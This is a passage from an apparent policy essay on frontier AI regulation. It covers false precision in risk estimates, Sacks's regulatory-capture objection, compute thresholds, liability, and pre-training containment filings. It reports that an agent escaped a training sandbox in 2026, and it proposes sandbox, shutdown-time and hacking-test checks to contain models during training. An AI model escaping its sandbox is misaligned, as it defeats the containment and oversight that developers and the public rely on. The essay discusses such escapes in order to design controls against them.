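A precise number can be badly misunderstood. *Taking control* describes the US nuclear regulator as requiring less than a 0.1 percent chance that a reactor will increase cancer risks for people nearby. Wasil and colleagues also use the 0.1 percent figure, but explain in a footnote that it means 0.1 percent of certain other risks Americans face. If 2 people in 1,000 die of cancer each year, 0.1 percent of that risk is 2 deaths per million people. Reading the figure as a 0.1 percent yearly chance of death would overstate the permitted risk by a factor of 500.

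Vague words don't solve the problem of false precision. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it assessed below 25 percent on defining risk tolerance, since thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A reader can't show that a developer has misjudged "acceptable" in the way they could find a mistake in a number with a stated unit. The regulator can limit false precision by requiring developers to give a range with each estimate and state which parts rest on measurement.

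### Regulatory capture and small firms

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks's argument that big AI companies can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that these costs would be too high for the many small custom models businesses use. Fixed costs do fall harder on small companies. A $5 million filing would take 0.05 percent of yearly revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, and 25 percent at a company with $20 million.

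VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, particularly those that people can download and modify to remove most safeguards. This is a reason not to exempt every small model, but it doesn't address the cost. Lawfare reports that Amodei has repeatedly stressed the need to spare smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier. Sacks doubted that a bill written by Anthropic would spare them. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the objection that the draft's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations would eventually cover much smaller startups.

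Sacks has a point about fixed thresholds. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years, and more companies will cross the threshold. A revenue test like California's would exempt small companies, including any that build a dangerous model. Limiting the full filing to models with dangerous capabilities would target the risk more directly.

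Insurance offers another way to reduce the cost. A small Florida insurer can use a hurricane model that the commission has already accepted instead of building its own. Similarly, a company that adapts an approved AI model for its own business could rely on the supplier's filing and prove only that its changes haven't made the model less safe. This would help the small custom models Sacks wants to protect, although the company would still have to test any new tools and permissions it gave the model.

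According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. Amodei wants both, and Mowshowitz quotes his view that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful even where regulators aren't checking. But it can't make a company pay more than it owns, so it is weakest for the largest harms.

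A remaining objection is that developers may propose rules out of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public while its chief executive proposed rules for the industry. A proposal can benefit its author and still be right. The risk of capture would be greater if developers also set the limits or chose their own evaluators, so the invented filing doesn't let Larch do either.

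### Harm before release

A filing before sale would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, because the models harmed outsiders during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. Amodei's plan therefore requires a risk assessment when training begins. At that point the developer has no finished model to test, so it can't produce evidence like Larch's.

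The developer can, however, prove claims about the containment. It could claim that the training environment has no route to the internet, that no password inside it opens a real system, and that staff can stop the run within five minutes. Before training starts, an outside team could attack the environment with the best existing model and time a practice shutdown. The developer would file again before using the new model internally and again before releasing it, with better evidence about the model each time.

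The first filing would still have to assume something about how capable the model will become. A sandbox that holds today's best model may not hold its successor, so the approval would cover training only up to a stated score on a set of hacking tests. The developer would run those tests at intervals during training. If the model exceeded that score, the developer would have to stop training until it had shown that the sandbox could hold a more capable model.
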